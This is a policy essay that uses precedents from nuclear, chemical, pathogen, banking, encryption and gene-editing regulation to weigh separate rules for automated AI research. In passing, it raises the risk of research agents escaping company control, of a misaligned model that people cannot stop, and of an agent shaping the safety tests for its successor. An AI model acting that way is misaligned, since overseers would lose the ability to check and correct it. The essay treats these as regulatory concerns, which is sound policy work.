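Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. By the standard measure of enrichment work, a plant that has reached 4% has done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade, and one that has reached 20% has done about nine-tenths.

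The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban uranium enrichment. It recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Inspectors try to detect quickly whether a "significant quantity" has gone missing, which for highly enriched uranium means 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Countries can exempt small amounts, and can withdraw material for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises don't have to accept these inspections.

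In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain much of the difference. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In Iran, inspectors gave plenty of warning but had no power to make the country stop enriching uranium. They reported a growing stock enriched to 60%, which exceeded 400 kilograms by the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

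Inspectors can use physics to work out how far uranium enriched to 20% is from bomb material, but nobody can say how far a company is from full automation when AI leads 26% of its research. Uranium is also easier to guard because stealing it reduces the stock, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

### Chemical precursors

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, regulates such precursors by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their civilian uses.

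| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin and its final ingredients | Almost none | One tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Declarations above 1 tonne a year per plant, inspections above 10 |
| 3 | Phosphorus trichloride | Pesticides and flame retardants | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year per plant, inspections above 200 |

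The schedules determine what governments must monitor, but the ban covers any toxic chemical or precursor that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies use so much of it, yet Syria still broke the convention when it dropped chlorine on its own towns. The lists can also lag behind the danger. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the convention's members did not agree to list that family of chemicals until 2019.

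By July 2023, international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. It is much harder to know how many attacks the rules on precursor chemicals prevented.

The convention offers a model for regulating something with many ordinary uses, because its duties get lighter as those uses become more common. The Chinese proposal for five levels of automated research has the same structure. But a list of restricted research tasks would probably go out of date much faster than a list of chemicals. The convention's broad ban wouldn't transfer well either, because it depends on hostile intent, and a company that lost control of its research agents would have had none.

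### Dangerous pathogen research

American policy on pathogens is the nearest precedent for regulating research itself. In 2012 two teams published experiments that made a deadly bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. Such work might help public health officials prepare for natural mutations, but an accident or theft could start a pandemic. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the government's later policies to these publications.

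The US government paused funding for some research that enhances pathogens in 2014. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The review exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production. A panel weighed the risks and benefits of each proposal, but the agency paying for the research did not have to follow its advice.

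The National Institutes of Health had referred only four projects to the panel by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. Over much of the same period, the institutes supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the most closely watched pathogens and toxins. Most of these probably didn't need the special review, but nobody could be sure the right ones got it. The GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the department had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

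The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) supplied one. An outcome counted if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it possible and highly unlikely. The policy also divided the research into two categories, each with a three-part test:

- **Category 1** covered work with a listed pathogen or toxin that experts expected to have one of nine outcomes, such as making the pathogen easier to spread. Reviewers also had to judge that someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm.
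- **Category 2** covered work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous to people, or to bring back an extinct one. Reviewers had to judge that the result might seriously threaten public health or national security. This research needed a further review by the government department responsible.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

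The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes and the possibility of "significant societal consequences", without a list of pathogens. The order called for suspending federal funding for such research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took 441 days.

The 2024 policy had left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. Under the order, which had no such list, officials suspended at least 22 awards for tuberculosis research, by the Treatment Action Group's count. They flagged twelve of these under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment, which tuberculosis researchers have to study. ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, complained that the stop-work orders covered experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years.

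The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that meets the definition and sends borderline proposals to a single independent board. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must stop immediately and tell the government within 24 hours. They or their institutions can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they break the rules. The board may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work isn't covered.

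The policy has large exemptions. It doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and it generally allows purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, until someone proposes to make one. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, covering all institutions would require a new law.

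Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strict. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said it could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive" depending on how officials apply it (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society argued for investing in safe laboratories and training instead of a ban (CIDRAP News, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue their guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees, so the policy has hardly any results yet.

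The benefits of the research are also still in dispute after more than a decade. The GAO found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but no agreement on how much it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

A rule on AI research "reasonably anticipated" to speed up progress would face the same problem. Officials would have to predict what the research would produce, and small changes in wording could decide whether the rule covered four projects or hundreds. A list would help, but lists can also hinder urgent work. Officials told the GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus to the government's list of tightly controlled pathogens would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories fighting the pandemic. The law let officials waive the requirements for only 60 days. A rule on automated research would need a similar emergency exemption, probably a longer one, in case a company needed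 its research agents to fix a dangerous model.

The comparison with pathogen research is weakest on enforcement. The US government pays for much of the country's pathogen research, so it can stop a project by withholding the money. The leading AI companies pay for their own research. The government could refuse to buy their products, but that would be a much weaker threat to a company with tens of billions of dollars in other revenue.

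### Bank leverage after 2008

A bank's leverage is the ratio of its assets to its own money, or equity. Suppose a bank buys $100 of assets with $95 of borrowed money and $5 of equity, so its leverage is 20. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has $99 of assets and $4 of equity. To get its leverage back to 20, it has to sell $19 of assets and use the money to repay debt. When many banks do this at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell again.

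Limits on bank leverage are the closest precedent for regulating a risk factor directly. Leverage can turn a modest loss on mortgages into a financial crisis, even though it doesn't create the bad mortgages. After 2008, regulators in the main financial centres agreed on the Basel III standards, which require large international banks to hold top-quality capital, mostly equity, worth at least 3% of their total exposures.

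Banks already had rules for particular risks, which required more capital against risky loans than against safe ones. The leverage rule is a backstop in case the risk estimates behind those rules are wrong. For $100 of mortgages that regulators consider moderately risky, the older rules might require $4 of capital. If regulators wrongly consider the same mortgages very safe, they might require only $1.60 under the older rules, but the leverage rule still requires $3.

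The two rules overlap, but the same capital counts towards both, so a bank does not have to hold it twice. The bank in the example needs $4 in the first case and $3 in the second, not the sum of the two requirements. This helps answer the objection that a category for automated research would count the same harm twice. One set of safeguards could satisfy both a cyber rule and a research rule, and a company would have to do only as much as the stricter rule required.

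Regulators also apply extra rules to institutions whose failure could bring down others. Each year, the Financial Stability Board names about thirty banks that fit this description, based on their size, complexity and links to other institutions. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the standards to banks with at least $100 billion.

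Silicon Valley Bank was below the main threshold, with roughly $210 billion in assets, but proved systemically important when it failed in March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the government invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all depositors.

The same board concluded in 2021 that the reforms had made the biggest banks more resilient. They got through the pandemic well, although central banks gave the markets enormous support. The rules have weakened over time. American officials designated four large nonbank companies, including the insurer AIG, as systemically important, but all four had lost that designation by the end of 2018. In late 2025 regulators relaxed the extra leverage requirement for the largest American banks.

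A regulator can calculate a bank's leverage from its audited accounts, and centuries of bank failures suggest roughly how much is too much. Automated research has no comparable measure or record of failures, and nothing quite like capital, which absorbs a loss whatever caused it. Extra human reviewers or a delay between models might give a company some margin for error, but nobody knows how many reviewers or how long a delay would be enough.

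### Encryption

In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition. It feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their messages. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country, but companies generally needed a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. There were exceptions for some uses, such as banking.

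Controls on encryption failed even though key length is an excellent trigger for regulation. Anyone can check it, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

Companies sold weakened products abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using his institute's spare computing power. Foreign firms could sell stronger products. Activists legally exported the code of one encryption program by printing it in a book, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Online shopping gave millions of ordinary people a reason to want strong encryption.

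The U.S. government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. The old rules still weakened security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak encryption those rules had required for exports.

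Automated AI research resembles encryption because the knowledge travels as code and many people have good uses for it. But an ordinary computer can run strong encryption, while frontier research needs enormous data centres. The feared harms differ too. Police who can't read a message can still follow a suspect or search a house, but there may be no such fallback against a misaligned model that people can't stop.

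### Gene editing

Gene editing lets scientists change DNA cheaply and precisely. The same technique can produce a tomato that stays fresh longer, a treatment for a blood disease or, in principle, a more dangerous microbe. Many governments regulate these products separately and have no general rule on gene editing.

Canadian regulators check whether a plant has a new trait that might make it harmful, regardless of how the breeder produced it. American regulators assess gene-editing therapies much as they assess other gene therapies, and in December 2023 they approved the first one based on CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. Results are hard to compare across countries, but this approach has allowed useful products to reach patients without a special law on gene editing.

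In the European Union, by contrast, the highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited crops fell under the EU's strict law on genetically modified organisms, even if the change could have arisen naturally. Scientists and plant breeders complained that two identical plants could face different rules depending on how they were made. In late 2025 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to exempt many edited plants from most of that law.

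Governments restrict a few specific uses of enabling technologies. Many countries ban editing embryos that will become children, because the changes could pass to later generations. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. The new American pathogen policy also bars federal funding for making mirror organisms, life forms built from mirror-image versions of normal molecules. These rules are narrow and target actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

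Opponents of a separate AI category can point out that regulating the product has worked reasonably well here. But the analogy depends on whether regulators can trust their tests of the product. Unlike an edited tomato, an AI research agent may help design its successor and the tests that decide whether that successor is safe.

### Four conditions for separate treatment

These cases suggest four conditions under which separate rules tend to work. The activity must pass through a physical or institutional choke point. The law needs a trigger that officials can measure. Legitimate users must be few, or have workable exemptions. And the harm must happen too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for governments to deal with it afterwards.

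| Case | Choke point | Measurable trigger | Few users or workable exemptions | Too fast or irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Yes, a few large plants | Yes, weight and enrichment level | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical precursors | Partly, factories | Yes, tonnes of listed chemicals | Yes, lighter duties for common chemicals | Yes |
| Pathogen research | Partly, federal grants | No, a forecast by experts | Disputed | Yes |
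| Bank leverage | Yes, supervised banks | Yes, audited accounts | Yes, size thresholds | Yes |
| Encryption exports | No | Yes, key length | No | Mostly no |
| Gene editing in general | No | Partly | No | Mostly no |
| Automated AI research | Partly | Good for spending, poor for automation | Depends on the duty | Plausible but unproven |

Six cases can't prove a rule, and separate treatment has had mixed results even where all four conditions held. Still, the encryption case shows that a measurable trigger isn't enough by itself. Policy can also become unstable without one, as in pathogen research, where the US government has rewritten or replaced its main rules three times since 2017.

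Regulators have a fairly good choke point while only a handful of companies can automate AI research at the frontier, but cheaper training could spread that ability, as ordinary computers spread encryption. Regulators also lack controls they have in other fields, because they don't fund these companies' research as they fund pathogen research, or license AI developers as they license banks.

A trigger based on research spending would be about as easy to check as one based on a bank's assets. A trigger based on the share of research that AI leads would be more like the "reasonably anticipated" standard, which requires judgment. Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying on size alone, since a company below the threshold could still matter a great deal.

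A broad restriction on automated AI research would have the same problem as the encryption controls, because almost every AI developer would need an exemption. A ban on full automation would be more like the bans on editing embryos, because full automation has no known users yet.

**Speed and reversibility.** This score is the least certain because nobody has seen automated research cause a catastrophe. Governments adopted the rules described here on nuclear weapons, poison gas and overstretched banks after Hiroshima, the gas attacks of the First World War and the crash of 2008 had shown what each could do. Pathogen policy is a closer precedent because it began with a fear about experiments, without a known disaster, and its critics still disagree about whether the rules are too loose or too strict.

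Automated research therefore meets the conditions better for some duties than for others. A duty to report would need only the choke point and a spending trigger, both of which exist. Compulsory safeguards would also need a reliable measure of automation, or a size threshold like the one for banks. A licence for ordinary automated research would not meet the third condition. A ban on full automation would meet it, but would need a better trigger than any yet proposed.
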